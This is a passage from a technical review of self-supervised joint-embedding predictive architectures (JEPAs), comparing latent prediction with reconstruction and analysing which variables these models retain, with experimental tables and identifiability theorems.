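| 4 | 5 | 0.5 |

Reconstruction is safer when the irrelevant variable is smaller than the important one, and latent matching is safer when it is larger. The two methods need the same help when the variables are the same size.

For several important components with variances $s_i$ and added variances $t_i$, Van Assel and colleagues define

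$$\delta = \min_i \frac{s_i}{s_i+t_i}, \qquad \eta^2 = \min_i \frac{s_i^2}{s_i+t_i}.$$

Reconstruction depends less than latent matching on well-chosen distortions if every irrelevant component has a variance below $\eta^2/\delta$, and the reverse is true if every one has a variance above it. When some variances fall on each side, the result doesn't determine which method depends less on the distortions. These thresholds hold even with unlimited data, so collecting more samples can't make up for badly chosen distortions. A supervised model, by contrast, learns to ignore the irrelevant components given enough labelled examples.

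The first row of the table also helps explain the moving-dot results. A background that never changes has $t = 0$, so it gets the top score of 1 under latent matching, however faint it is. Under reconstruction, its score equals its variance, so a faint enough background is not selected. The dot experiments used nonlinear networks, so the table applies to them only by analogy.

Someone looking for unknown variables can't check the condition, because it requires knowing which components are irrelevant and how large they are. Van Assel and colleagues recommend latent prediction for most real data, arguing that irrelevant variation there is usually large. They support this with tests on ImageNet images corrupted by pixelation, Gaussian noise or blur. Between the mildest and most severe corruption, a masked autoencoder lost 25.1 per cent of its accuracy on average. BYOL lost 12.4 per cent, and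 DINO, another method that matches latents of distorted copies, lost 10.5 per cent. These methods also differ in how they distort their training images, and BYOL used a different type of network, so the gap can't be attributed to the prediction target alone.

### The same masks with different targets

A fairer test changes the target and little else. In *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) trained the same encoder and predictor on 100 ImageNet classes, once to predict latents and once to predict pixels. They repeated this with hidden regions of different shapes but equal total area. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe.

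| Hidden region | Pixel target (%) | Latent target (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered patches | 55.1 | 40.8 |
| Thin strips | 52.9 | 40.3 |
| Twelve small blocks | 59.2 | 49.1 |
| Four blocks | 59.8 | 64.3 |
| Two blocks | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| One block | 58.3 | 62.9 |

The best latent model beats the best pixel model by 5.5 points, but when the hidden patches are scattered, the pixel model scores 14 points higher. Xie and Alanwar attribute this reversal to a shortcut. When each hidden patch has visible neighbours, simple interpolation can recover its local appearance. An encoder that represents mostly local appearance then produces targets that are easy to predict, and nothing in the loss pushes it to represent more. The encoder can't make pixel targets easier to predict in this way, because the input fixes them.

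To check the explanation, they replaced the moving target with one from a frozen encoder that already represented the content of images. The gap between scattered patches and blocks was 19 points with the moving target and 1.5 with the frozen one, on the same hardware. Littwin and colleagues treat the regression coefficients as given, but in practice the mask helps determine them, so a badly chosen mask can make uninteresting variables the most predictable.

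### Brain recordings and text

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, where signals from blinks and muscle movements are often much larger than the signal of interest. Latent prediction should have the advantage when irrelevant variation is this large. In *Laya*, Panchavati, Nariai and colleagues (2026) trained an EEG model with latent prediction and SIGReg, and two reconstruction versions with the same architecture and data. They scored linear probes by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

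| Target | Ten clinical tasks | Four imagined-movement tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Latents | 0.603 | 0.395 |
| Early features, before the main encoder | 0.567 | 0.389 |
| Raw signal | 0.529 | 0.390 |

On clinical tasks, the latent target wins by 7.4 points over the raw signal. On imagined movement, the three are practically tied.

Panchavati and colleagues also compared two sizes of Laya with four published models that rely mainly on reconstruction, and the results varied by task in ways the averages don't show. A version of Laya came first on five of the ten clinical tasks, including Parkinson's disease (0.708 against 0.562 for the best competitor) and mild brain injury (0.815 against 0.682). Reconstruction models came first on the other five, including epilepsy (0.696 against 0.657), schizophrenia (0.562 against 0.502) and sleep stages (0.267 against 0.185). These models also differ from Laya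 in architecture and data, so the matched comparison is better evidence about the objective.

Laya was the best model at detecting whether a recording contained an artefact, scoring 0.737 against 0.725, so its latents evidently keep some information about artefacts. This doesn't fit well with the idea that latent prediction filters them out. However, Laya's latents seem less sensitive to added noise. At a moderate noise level, Laya kept 91 per cent of its accuracy at detecting abnormal recordings, while a leading reconstruction model kept 78 per cent.

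For text, the evidence comes from a mixture of the two losses. Boukhari (2026), in *Predict and Reconstruct*, trained one encoder on Wikipedia to fill in masked words, and a second to do that and predict latents of hidden spans as well. Linear probes on the two encoders gave similar results:

| Task | Both losses | Masked words only |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy, %) | 67.6 | 68.7 |
| Recognising paraphrases (F1 score, %) | 63.1 | 59.8 |
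| Whether one sentence implies another (accuracy, %) | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Similarity of meaning (rank correlation) | 0.281 | 0.283 |

The mixture was clearly ahead on paraphrases and slightly behind on the rest. The difference was larger when Boukhari probed for which words a sentence contained. With one way of combining the word vectors, the mixture scored 5 to 9 points lower on all five datasets, while probes for the datasets' own labels differed by about a point at most. Adding latent prediction thus removed some information about wording without clearly adding information about meaning. Boukhari trained both encoders for only three passes through the data and didn't train one on latent prediction alone, so the experiment can't show what information that objective would keep by itself.

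We have reason to expect latent prediction to work less well on text than on images. After "she ordered a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are likely. A model that fills in words can give each a probability of one half. A JEPA that minimises squared error has to output a single point, and the best point is the average of the two latents, which may represent neither drink. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* argues that this is less of a problem for image patches, because their surroundings usually narrow down what they can contain. In text, an encoder can reduce the error by giving "tea" and "coffee" nearly the same latent. This would explain the loss of word identity in Boukhari's mixture, although the experiment didn't directly test whether it happened.

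## Is a variable that cannot be predicted always dropped?

The traffic light turns red or green at random, but the cyclist depends on it. Ranking variables by how well each predicts itself assumes they are independent, and would put the light last, next to the flicker. Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether JEPAs keep a variable like this. In one, JEPAs lost a random bit that decided an agent's reward. The other argues that JEPA training selects variables as a set, so it can keep an unpredictable variable that helps predict the others.

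### A random bit that decides the reward

Pendharkar (2026), in *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features*, sorts variables by whether an agent's actions can change them and whether they affect its reward. For someone waiting to cross the street, the traffic light is relevant but uncontrollable. *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024) describes an earlier method, Denoised MDP (2022), that sorted information in the same way. Denoised MDP counted only controllable, reward-related information as useful, so it tended to overlook uncontrollable factors even when they affected the reward.

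Pendharkar's images are 12 by 12 pixels. A 3 by 3 patch in one corner shows a single bit. The background is a sum of four wave patterns that shift in a fixed way, so it is fully predictable. When the bit is relevant, the agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing the action that matches it. When the bit is controllable, its next value depends on the agent's action. Otherwise it keeps its present value with probability $p$. At $p = 1$ the bit never changes, and at $p = 0.5$ it is equally likely to stay the same or flip. Changing $p$ makes the bit more or less predictable without changing its effect on the reward.

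The main experiments use $p = 0.5$, random actions, 128 latent coordinates and three runs per method. All methods share an encoder design. The JEPAs have a moving-average target encoder, and variance and covariance penalties like VICReg's. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a linear probe for the bit, where chance is 50%.

| Training | Controllable, relevant | Controllable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, irrelevant | Uncontrollable, relevant |
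|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel reconstruction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| JEPA | 51 | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| JEPA, predictor receives the action | 51 | 51 | 52 | 52 |
| JEPA, also recovers the action | 67 | 67 | 52 | 52 |
| JEPA, also predicts the reward | 100 | 51 | 52 | 100 |

The plain JEPA lost the uncontrollable bit that decides the reward, with a linear probe recovering it at 51 per cent accuracy in the paper's main comparison. A nonlinear estimate of the mutual information between the latent and the bit was also zero, so the bit wasn't hidden in a form that a linear probe can't read. The latent had not collapsed either, since its effective rank was between 38 and 42. Reconstruction kept every bit, relevant or not, while the JEPA that also predicted the reward kept only the two relevant ones.

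Without rewards, each method scored the same on relevant and irrelevant bits. When actions are random, the images and actions have the same statistics whether or not the bit affects the reward, so a method that never receives the reward can't distinguish the two cases. The experiment therefore shows that relevance doesn't influence JEPAs unless the training data reflect it, not that JEPAs are biased against relevant variables.

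Predictability does affect whether a variable is kept. In a second environment with larger images, the JEPA retained the bit perfectly at $p = 1$ but with only 61 per cent accuracy at $p = 0.5$. The 61 per cent figure varied a lot between runs, and another set of runs in the same environment gave 52 per cent.

Increasing the number of latent coordinates from 16 to 1,024 raised the JEPA's accuracy in Pendharkar's first environment only from 51 to 56 per cent. Adding a few reward labels helped much more. Accuracy reached 72 per cent when 1 per cent of the transitions were labelled, 77 per cent when 2 per cent were, and 100 per cent when 5 per cent were.

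### Selecting a set of variables

Levy and colleagues consider everything the latent retains at once. Let $S$ be a set of variables, $Y$ their joint values now and $Y'$ their joint values at the next step. The set's predictive information is the mutual information $I(Y;Y')$ between the two. Their central result is that a perfectly trained JEPA retains a set

$$S^* \in \arg\max_{S\ \text{feasible}} I(Y;Y'),$$

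which they call the *predictive closure*. A set is feasible if some encoder can represent it and it exactly fills the latent's capacity.

Researchers had already used predictive information to choose a representation. *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis* (2019) searches directly for the subspace of a recording that has the most of it, where past and future are windows of several steps. Levy and colleagues argue that JEPA training does something similar without computing the quantity. Their proof has three steps:

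1. Assume that the regularizer gives every encoder's latents the same distribution, as SIGReg tries to do. At a fixed numerical precision, all latents then have the same entropy $H$, which is the capacity that a feasible set has to fill.
2. Assume that the best predictor's errors are Gaussian, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $k$ coordinates. The expected squared error is then $k\sigma^2$, and the uncertainty that remains about the next latent is $\tfrac{k}{2}\log(2\pi e\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. Both increase with $\sigma^2$, so the encoder with the lowest error is also the one whose present latent gives the most information about its next latent.
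3. The latent determines the values of all the variables it retains, and those values together determine the latent. The information between successive latents therefore equals the predictive information of the retained set.

The second step treats squared error as a Gaussian log-likelihood, an interpretation that *VJEPA* (2026) also gives.

If $X$ is the whole present observation, the predictive information splits into

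$$I(Y;Y') = H - \underbrace{H(Y'\mid X)}_{\text{aleatoric uncertainty}} - \underbrace{I(X;Y'\mid Y)}_{\text{predictive leakage}}.$$

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is the uncertainty about the set's next values that remains even when everything in the present is visible. Flicker adds to it. *Predictive leakage* is the information that the present observation contains about those next values beyond what the set itself contains. A latent that holds the cyclist but not the light has leakage, because the light would help predict what the cyclist does next. Zero leakage means that the set predicts its own next values as well as the full observation does. This condition is called informational closure. *Towards designing artificial universes for artificial agents under interaction closure* (2014) traces it to a 2006 paper by Bertschinger and colleagues, and *Software in the natural world* (2024) uses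 it to determine when a large-scale description of a system needs no reference to the small scale.

### The light and the cyclist in bits

Let $L$ be the light, which is red or green with equal probability at every step, and let $C$ be the cyclist, whose next state copies the light's current state.

- The light alone has 0 bits of predictive information, because its next colour is random.
- The cyclist alone also has 0 bits. The cyclist's next state copies the present light, while the present state copied the previous light, and the two colours are independent.
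- The pair has 1 bit, because the present light determines the cyclist's next state.

The light alone has one bit of aleatoric uncertainty, and the cyclist alone has one bit of leakage. Together they have two bits of entropy, including one bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no leakage.

Now suppose the latent has room for two bits, and the street also has two shop signs. Each sign stays on or off from one step to the next, except that it flips with probability $p$, independently of the other. A sign has $1 - h(p)$ bits of predictive information, where

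$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

At $p = 0.11$, $h(p)$ is about one half, so the two signs together have 1 bit of predictive information, the same as the light and the cyclist together. If the signs flip less often than this, the latent keeps them and drops both the light and the cyclist, and if they flip more often, it keeps the light and the cyclist. Keeping the light with one sign would add no predictive information beyond the sign's own.

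In general, adding a variable $\varphi$ to a set increases the set's predictive information by

$$I(\varphi;Y'\mid Y) + I(Y,\varphi;\varphi'\mid Y')$$

and uses up $H(\varphi\mid Y)$ bits of capacity. The first term is what the variable's present value adds to the prediction of the others. The second is what the enlarged set reveals about the variable's own future, beyond what the others' next values already reveal. For the light, the second term is always zero, while the first is 1 bit if the set contains the cyclist and zero if it doesn't. For flicker, both terms are zero whatever else the set contains. When all variables evolve independently, the first term vanishes and the second no longer depends on the rest of the set, so we can go back to judging variables one at a time.

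### Tests with picture collages

Levy and colleagues tested the theory on collages of small photographs, where they could set the dependence between the parts. The latent had only three coordinates, so the variables had to compete. They used SIGReg and trained each configuration three times, except in one experiment described below. They then used probes to decode the light or detect whether a particular photograph was at a given position.

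In the first experiment, a collage contains two photographs, A and B, and a small light. At every step, a new photograph replaces one of the two. With probability $q$, the light's colour determines which one is replaced (A if green, B if red). Otherwise a coin toss determines it. The light's next colour is always random and each photograph has a 50 per cent chance of being replaced, whatever the value of $q$, so $q$ changes only how useful the light is for predicting which photograph will be replaced.

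As $q$ increased, the probe decoded the light more accurately. If the latent identifies both photographs, the light adds about 0.05 bits at $q = 0.25$, 0.19 at 0.5, 0.46 at 0.75 and 1 at $q = 1$, and it uses one bit of capacity in every case. The JEPA had also partly learned to use the dependence between the parts. At $q = 1$, its prediction was closer to the true next collage than to an impossible alternative 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. With a larger SIGReg weight, $q$ had less effect on how accurately the probe decoded the light.

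Another experiment tested whether one set of variables can displace another. Four photographs formed two pairs, A/B and C/D. At the next step, each position held either a copy of its partner's photograph or a new one. In A/B, the copying probabilities were 1 and 0.6. In C/D, D was copied to C's position with probability 0.9, while the experimenters raised the probability of copying C to D's position from 0.60 to 1. This made C and D easier to decode and A and B harder. In all three runs, A/B was the better represented pair at the start of this range and C/D at the end, although nothing about A and B had changed.

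A set can also be too large for the latent to keep. Here A and B had a copying probability of 0.85 and competed with a cycle of 2, 4, 8 or 16 photographs, each copied to the next position with an average probability of 0.93. The probes did worse on the cycle's members as the cycle grew, and at 16 photographs A and B were better represented than those members in all three runs. To see why, suppose a latent has room for two photographs. If it holds both members of a two-photograph cycle, each helps predict the other. If it holds two neighbours from a cycle of 16, only one helps predict the other, and the rest of the dependence is lost as leakage.

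This last experiment is harder to interpret than the others because the photographs in the cycle had to become smaller as their number grew, which may also have made them harder to recognise. With a lower SIGReg weight, the larger cycle still became harder to decode, but A and B overtook it in only one of three runs.

### Why Pendharkar's bit disappears

Nothing else in Pendharkar's images depends on the uncontrollable bit, because the background moves by itself and the reward isn't part of the image. Like flicker, the bit therefore adds nothing to the set's predictive information, so the theory of predictive closure implies that a JEPA with limited capacity should drop it. Levy and colleagues give this explanation for Pendharkar's result.

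A variable that cannot be predicted may still be retained if it helps to predict something else. Pendharkar writes that prediction-based methods cannot retain an uncontrollable, relevant variable because the agent can't predict it, which is too general. Suppose the reward appeared in the next image as a bright square, and the predictor received the agent's action. The present bit would then determine whether the square appears, so the theory would favour an encoder that retains both. Neither paper tested this.

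The effect also has to appear within the span the model predicts. If the cyclist reacted two steps after the light changed, and nothing visible in between recorded the old colour, a JEPA that predicts one step ahead would gain nothing from encoding the light. A longer time step would help.

### Steering with rewards and reconstruction

A researcher who knows which quantity needs explaining can add a loss for predicting it. *Why and How Auxiliary Tasks Improve JEPA Representations* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves what this guarantees in a deterministic world. Its JEPA predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action, while a second network predicts the chosen quantity, such as the reward, from the latent. If both errors reach zero, two observations must have different latents whenever that quantity differs between them now or would differ after the same sequence of actions.

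One experiment used images containing between zero and eight objects. Each action adds or removes one object, and the reward is 1 only at one particular count. The theorem requires at least nine clusters of latents, at least one for each count, even though the reward has only two values. If the rewarded count is four, for example, images with two and three objects both have a reward of 0, but adding one object changes the reward to 1 only for the image with three. If the two images had the same latent, the predictor would give the same next latent for both, and the network couldn't predict both rewards from it. The same argument applies to any two counts, though it may take several actions before their rewards differ.

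Training the encoder on both the reward and latent prediction produced nine clusters, one for each count. Training it on the reward alone produced only three rough groups, and training it on latent prediction alone made it collapse. So the two objectives together made the encoder keep the variable that determines future rewards, not just the reward itself.

A decoder could not recover the objects' shape or colour from these latents. Both stay constant throughout a sequence, and JEPAs usually favour such variables. But this JEPA had no separate anti-collapse term, so nothing in its training pushed the latents to encode more than the reward required. The theorem doesn't guarantee this selectivity, because it establishes which observations must have different latents but not which must share one. During training, the clusters sometimes spread into large blobs, and the published plots show the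 moments when they were most compact.

Levy and colleagues found a similar indirect effect when they added a loss for reconstructing a coarse version of photograph C. At the largest weight on this loss, the probes decoded D almost as well as C, although D was never a reconstruction target, and A and B became harder to decode. To reconstruct C, the latent has to encode it. Including D then adds less prediction error, because C and D help predict each other. This experiment had only one run per setting, and more weight on reconstruction didn't always improve decoding.

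If the theory is right, a researcher could help an encoder retain a variable that is hard to measure by adding a loss for a related variable that is easy to measure. On the street corner, a loss for the cyclist's movements should help the encoder retain the light. This is a risk if the researcher wants only the targeted variable, because the encoder may also retain related variables and lose something else to make room for them.

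### Steering with information the predictor receives

Giving the predictor information as input that it does not have to predict can also influence which variables are kept. This makes the next values of some variables easier to predict, so sets containing those variables are more likely to be selected. For example, giving the predictor the wind speed should favour keeping the movement of a flag.

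Levy and colleagues tested this by passing photograph C to the predictor through a separate encoder. D became easier to decode when its chance of being a copy of C was 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95, as they expected, but harder at 0.60. The theory doesn't explain what happened to the other pair. A became easier to decode at every setting, while B became harder at most of them. This is odd because A's next photograph is always a copy of B, so a latent that keeps A and loses B lacks the information needed to predict A. But the probes read only the main latent, and the separate encoder may have carried some of the missing information.

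An agent's action is also information of this kind. The theory suggests that a JEPA whose predictor receives actions should favour what those actions affect. Levy and colleagues didn't test real actions, though, and the evidence from other experiments is mostly against a strong effect. In Pendharkar's table, the JEPA that receives the action does no better than chance even on the controllable bits, which it could in principle predict without error.

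In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) trained LeWorldModel, the video JEPA with SIGReg, on scenes in which an agent moves a small disc to push small objects into coloured zones. The latent failed to capture the disc, even though the predictor received the actions. A probe that estimated the disc's position from the latent had an error of 163 pixels, compared with about 165 for always guessing the average position. Planning with the model succeeded in 3 of 1,200 attempts.

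They attribute this to how little of the frame responds to the actions. Random actions changed 0.37 per cent of the frame per prediction step, compared with 0.64 per cent in the standard block-pushing task, where the model works. Making the objects twice as wide didn't help, because the disc still rarely moved them. When they made the objects lighter and the disc larger and faster, the share rose to 1.65 per cent and planning succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts.

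Predictive information alone doesn't explain this. If the predictor is given the action, the disc's next position is easy to predict, even if the disc covers few pixels. But many other sets of variables may be just as easy to predict, and the theory doesn't determine which set training will produce. In practice, an encoder may more easily learn variables that change many pixels.

Training the model to *recover* the action from two successive latents worked much better. With this extra loss, the probe's error on the disc fell to 8.5 pixels, and planning succeeded in about 35 per cent of attempts. When Strohm and colleagues shuffled the actions so they no longer matched the images, the success rate fell back to 0.2 per cent.

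The objects' positions also became readable, although the action doesn't determine them. This could be another case of indirect steering, since the disc's position helps predict where the objects will go, but Strohm and colleagues present the result as an empirical finding. The effect isn't reliable, since recovering the action in the earlier Pong experiment kept the bats but lost the ball.

Training a model to recover actions helps it retain a variable like the traffic light only if the recorded actions depend on the light. Pendharkar found that an action-recovering objective stayed at chance on the relevant but uncontrollable bit when actions were random. It retained the bit perfectly when the recorded agent usually chose the rewarded action, because the action then revealed the bit. In recordings of people obeying a traffic light, their actions would similarly give information about the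 light.

Some methods discard uncontrollable variables on purpose. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) uses action recovery as the only safeguard against collapse, aiming to keep what the agent controls and discard distractors. *CF-JEPA* (Byrd, Wright and Ha, 2026) divides the latent into 128 coordinates for controllable content and 64 for everything else, and plans with only the first 128. In a task where a simulated arm reaches for a target, with two coloured rectangles added as distractors, CF-JEPA succeeded in 48 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for the method in *Sensorimotor World Models* and 7 per cent for LeWorldModel.

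That is a large gain when the uncontrollable variables are irrelevant, but a planner that ignored the second part of the latent would also ignore the traffic light. *CausalDreamer* (2026) uses both actions and rewards to divide its representation into four groups, one of which is for variables that are uncontrollable but affect the reward.

### Assumptions that the experiments strain

The theory doesn't directly explain why Pendharkar's JEPA still lost the bit with 1,024 latent coordinates. The proof assumes that the observation contains more information than the latent can hold, so keeping one variable can mean losing another. Pendharkar's images contain only a regularly moving background and one bit, and a latent that large should have room for both.

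The encoder probably drops the random bit because it can satisfy the safeguard's variance and covariance penalties without it. As with the square of the daylight, it can fill the latent with nonlinear functions of the background, which are all predictable. The effective rank of about 40 fits this explanation, since the background is made of only four wave patterns. Adding the random bit would increase the prediction error without reducing the penalties, however many coordinates there are.

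SIGReg penalises such duplicates, so a large latent trained with it might encode the bit, and perhaps any flicker in the image too. Pendharkar didn't try SIGReg, and Levy and colleagues used it with only three latent coordinates. The two sets of experiments also differ in whether the random variable predicts anything else.

The step from squared error to information is also only approximate. Suppose the latent stores each bit as a coordinate with the values $1$ and $-1$. If it holds the light and the cyclist, the error is 1 for the light and 0 for the cyclist, which makes 1 in total. A shop sign that flips with probability $p$ has a one-step correlation of $1-2p$, so two signs have a total error of

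$$2\big[1-(1-2p)^2\big].$$

This equals 1 at $p = 0.146$, whereas the tie in predictive information was at $p = 0.11$. The two measures therefore favour different variables when the signs flip 13 per cent of the time. The signs then have less predictive information than the light and the cyclist (0.89 bits compared with 1 bit), but also a lower squared error (0.90 compared with 1). A JEPA that minimises squared error would keep the signs.

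The disagreement arises because the proof assumes Gaussian errors of equal size in every coordinate. Here all the error is in the light's coordinate, and the light's next value is one of two points. Without the Gaussian assumption, Levy and colleagues show only that lowering the squared error raises a lower bound on the predictive information. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) replaces the single predicted point with a distribution over latents, which seems better suited to a light that can turn either red or green.

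Even when the objective favours the right set, training may not find it. Ranking variables by the eigenvalues of the transition operator $T$ assumes that the system has the same statistics forwards and backwards in time. The light and the cyclist violate this assumption, because the cyclist follows the light and not the other way round. With both variables coded as $1$ and $-1$, we have

$$TL = 0, \qquad TC = L, \qquad T^2C = 0.$$

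The light predicts the cyclist perfectly, but the only eigenvalue on these two variables is zero, so ranking by eigenvalue keeps neither. A *singular value decomposition* does find the dependence, because it pairs a function with the function it predicts, and the two may differ. Here it pairs $L$ with $C$, with a singular value of 1.

Tang and colleagues point out that a single encoder has to compromise because it computes both the predictor's input and its target. For example, when the latent has only one coordinate, the prediction error is 1 if that coordinate holds the light or the cyclist alone. If it holds $(L+C)/\sqrt2$, its correlation with its own next value is 0.5 and the error falls to 0.75. The mixture is therefore the best of these three coordinates, and a probe could use it to guess the light correctly 75 per cent of the time.

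Tang and colleagues designed a difficult three-state system to show how badly training can go. The first two states each lead to the second or third with equal probability, and the third always leads back to the first. Across 100 random starting points, training a single encoder with a stop-gradient mostly stalled near its initial value, while training two encoders, one to predict forwards in time and the other backwards, improved steadily. On randomly generated systems without time symmetry, a single encoder usually improved a great deal, though not always to the best possible value.

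## Does each learned coordinate match one variable?

A latent with one coordinate had to mix the light with the cyclist because it couldn't represent them separately. Adding coordinates doesn't solve this, because *Social-JEPA* showed that an invertible matrix can mix a JEPA's coordinates while its predictions stay perfect. A latent can therefore encode every variable without any coordinate matching just one of them.

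Suppose an object's position $p$ and colour $c$ are independent, have variance 1 and change equally fast. An encoder with two coordinates could output $p$ and $c$ themselves, or it could output

$$a = \frac{p+c}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{p-c}{\sqrt2}.$$

The mixtures $a$ and $b$ also have variance 1, no correlation with each other and the same one-step correlation as $p$ and $c$. A linear probe recovers position and colour perfectly from either pair. But a researcher who tries to interpret $a$ will find that it rises both when the object moves right and when the object gets redder.

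The change from $(p, c)$ to $(a, b)$ is a *rotation*, which here can include a reflection. Rotating the latents and the predictions together doesn't change the distance between them, so the squared error stays the same even when the predictions are imperfect. Rotation doesn't change whitening penalties or SIGReg either. At best, these losses can recover the true variables up to a rotation. An *identifiability* theorem gives conditions under which every latent that minimises the loss must equal the true variables, up to a stated ambiguity. In *linear identifiability*, that ambiguity is any invertible linear map.

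### Gaussian variables

Klindt and colleagues proved such a theorem for LeJEPA. Let $v = (v_1, \dots, v_N)$ be the variables, and let $h(v)$ be the latent that the encoder computes from the resulting observation. They assume the following:

- The variables are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance 1.
- Each variable evolves as $v_i' = r v_i + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\eta_i$, where $\eta_i$ is fresh Gaussian noise. All the variables have the same correlation $r$, between 0 and 1.
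- The observation can depend on the variables in any complicated way, as long as an encoder could still recover them from it.
- The latent has exactly $N$ coordinates, and SIGReg has succeeded in giving it a standard Gaussian distribution.
- There is no predictor, so the loss is $\mathbb{E}\lVert h(v') - h(v)\rVert^2$.

Under these assumptions the loss is at least $2(1-r)N$, and it reaches that value only if $h(v) = Qv$ for some rotation $Q$. In that case, the encoder has undone the camera's transformation of the variables, except for the rotation.

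The proof measures how much each kind of distortion costs. We can split any latent coordinate into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, where the part of degree $d$ accounts for a share $w_d$ of its variance. These parts are the Hermite polynomials that caused the duplicates of the daylight. A part of degree $d$ has a one-step correlation of $r^d$, so the whole coordinate has a correlation of

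$$w_1 r + w_2 r^2 + w_3 r^3 + \dots \le r,$$

with equality only if the coordinate is entirely linear. At $r = 0.9$, for example, a linear coordinate adds 0.2 to the loss. If a tenth of its variance is quadratic, its correlation falls to 0.891 and it adds 0.218. Once every coordinate is linear, the requirement that they have variance 1 and no correlation with each other leaves only rotations.

This argument relies only on whitening, the same constraint that let duplicates of the daylight displace the crowding. Here the $N$ variables fill all $N$ coordinates and leave none for duplicates, because each variable has correlation $r$ and every duplicate has at most $r^2$.

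Training never reaches the exact minimum, so Klindt and colleagues also bound the damage. Let $\delta$ be the excess loss and $\varepsilon$ the distance between the latents' covariance matrix and the identity. Then some rotation $Q$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert h(v) - Qv\rVert^2 \le D + (\varepsilon + D)^2, \qquad D = \frac{\delta}{2r(1-r)}.$$

With ten variables, perfect whitening and an excess loss of 0.01, the bound is 1.2 per cent of the total variance at $r = 0.95$ but 7.6 per cent at $r = 0.99$. When the variables barely change between observations, even a badly distorted latent has a loss close to the minimum.

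They also prove a converse, which assumes that the variables are still independent, that each changes by some function of its present value plus independent noise, and that their distribution, whatever it is, stays the same over time. If every whitened latent that minimises the loss is linear in the variables, the variables must be Gaussian.

A nonlinear probe can still recover a single non-Gaussian variable from a JEPA, because the slowest function of the variable always rises or always falls with it. For example, if a ball wanders at random between walls at $-1$ and $1$ and is equally likely to be anywhere between them, the slowest function of its position $x$ is $\sin(\pi x/2)$, which flattens out near the walls. A linear fit still explains 98.6 per cent of the variance in position, even though the position's distribution is far from Gaussian.

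### Angles and directions

Some variables don't take values on a line. The direction of a camera is a point on a sphere, and the angle of a wheel returns to its starting value after a full turn. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to such cases. Suppose the true state is equally likely to be anywhere on a sphere and moves over it at random, and the safeguard forces the latents to be uniform on a sphere too. Then every optimal latent is a rotation of the true state.

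This is compatible with the converse for Gaussian variables, which assumed independent coordinates with noise added to each. The coordinates of a point on a sphere aren't independent, since their squares must add up to a constant. But in both cases, the coordinates are the slowest functions of the state, and no nonlinear function is equally slow.

The sphere even has an advantage over Gaussian variables. In three dimensions, its most correlated nonlinear feature has correlation $r^3$, compared with $r^2$ in the Gaussian case. At $r = 0.95$, this roughly halves the distortion possible for a given excess loss. The advantage shrinks as the dimension grows.

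Nicollier and colleagues tested three worlds with three target distributions. A robot's position was Gaussian, a camera's viewing direction lay on a sphere, and the angles of an arm's two joints lay on a torus. The table gives the percentage of variance in the true state that a linear probe explained.

| True state | Gaussian target | Spherical target | Torus target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 99.5 | 90.9 | 60.6 |
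| Viewing direction | 66.9 | 99.8 | 92.1 |
| Two joint angles | 49.3 | 73.7 | 99.6 |

The matching target scored higher each time, but the last figure covers only the five runs out of ten that succeeded. The other five averaged 59.7 per cent. The table also somewhat overstates the advantage of matching, because the Gaussian target had two coordinates, while writing a direction this way takes three numbers and writing two angles takes four. A larger experiment partly corrected for this by giving the Gaussian target as many coordinates as the true state. With 128 degrees of freedom, the Gaussian target reached 79.5 per cent and the matching target 96.7.

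For the two joint angles, the matching target makes the variables linearly readable and also gives each angle its own pair of coordinates. The theorem allows only rotations that map the set of possible states onto itself. If we write the angles as $(\cos\alpha, \sin\alpha, \cos\beta, \sin\beta)$, such a rotation can shift the zero point of an angle, reverse its direction or swap the two angles, but it can't blend them. But to use this target, a researcher would have to know beforehand that the system consists of two angles, which is much of what the method was supposed to discover.

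### From two variables to 4,096

The experiments of Klindt and colleagues with artificial Gaussian variables agree closely with their theorem. In one, the "camera" rotated each point of a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud around the centre by an angle proportional to its distance from the centre. The resulting spiral is highly nonlinear, but it leaves the cloud as a whole exactly Gaussian. LeJEPA undid the spiral, which only its comparison of successive observations could have done, because the raw observations already satisfy SIGReg.

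They then increased the number of variables from 2 to 4,096, using an encoder that could, by design, invert the mixing exactly. Up to 2,048 variables, a linear probe explained more than 99.9 per cent of the variance with either SIGReg or VICReg's penalties. At 4,096, it explained only about 66 per cent with either method, because each batch had only 256 observations. Raising the batch size to 1,024 brought SIGReg back to 99.9 per cent. With InfoNCE, the probe explained only 57 to 73 per cent at 64 variables or more, which the paper attributes to a distance scale that stayed fixed as the latents grew longer.

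The results depended more on SIGReg's weight than these figures show. In two dimensions, they were best when SIGReg had 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the total weight. When it had half the weight, the latents were Gaussian but contained almost no information about the variables.

For the simulated robot arm, the team replaced the recorded movements with joint angles that satisfied the theorem's assumptions. At $r = 0.99$, a linear probe explained 95 per cent of the variance in the angles, against about 80 per cent for the recorded movements at the best overall time step. The arm and the rendering were the same in both cases, so how a system moves during recording affects which variables a JEPA can recover.

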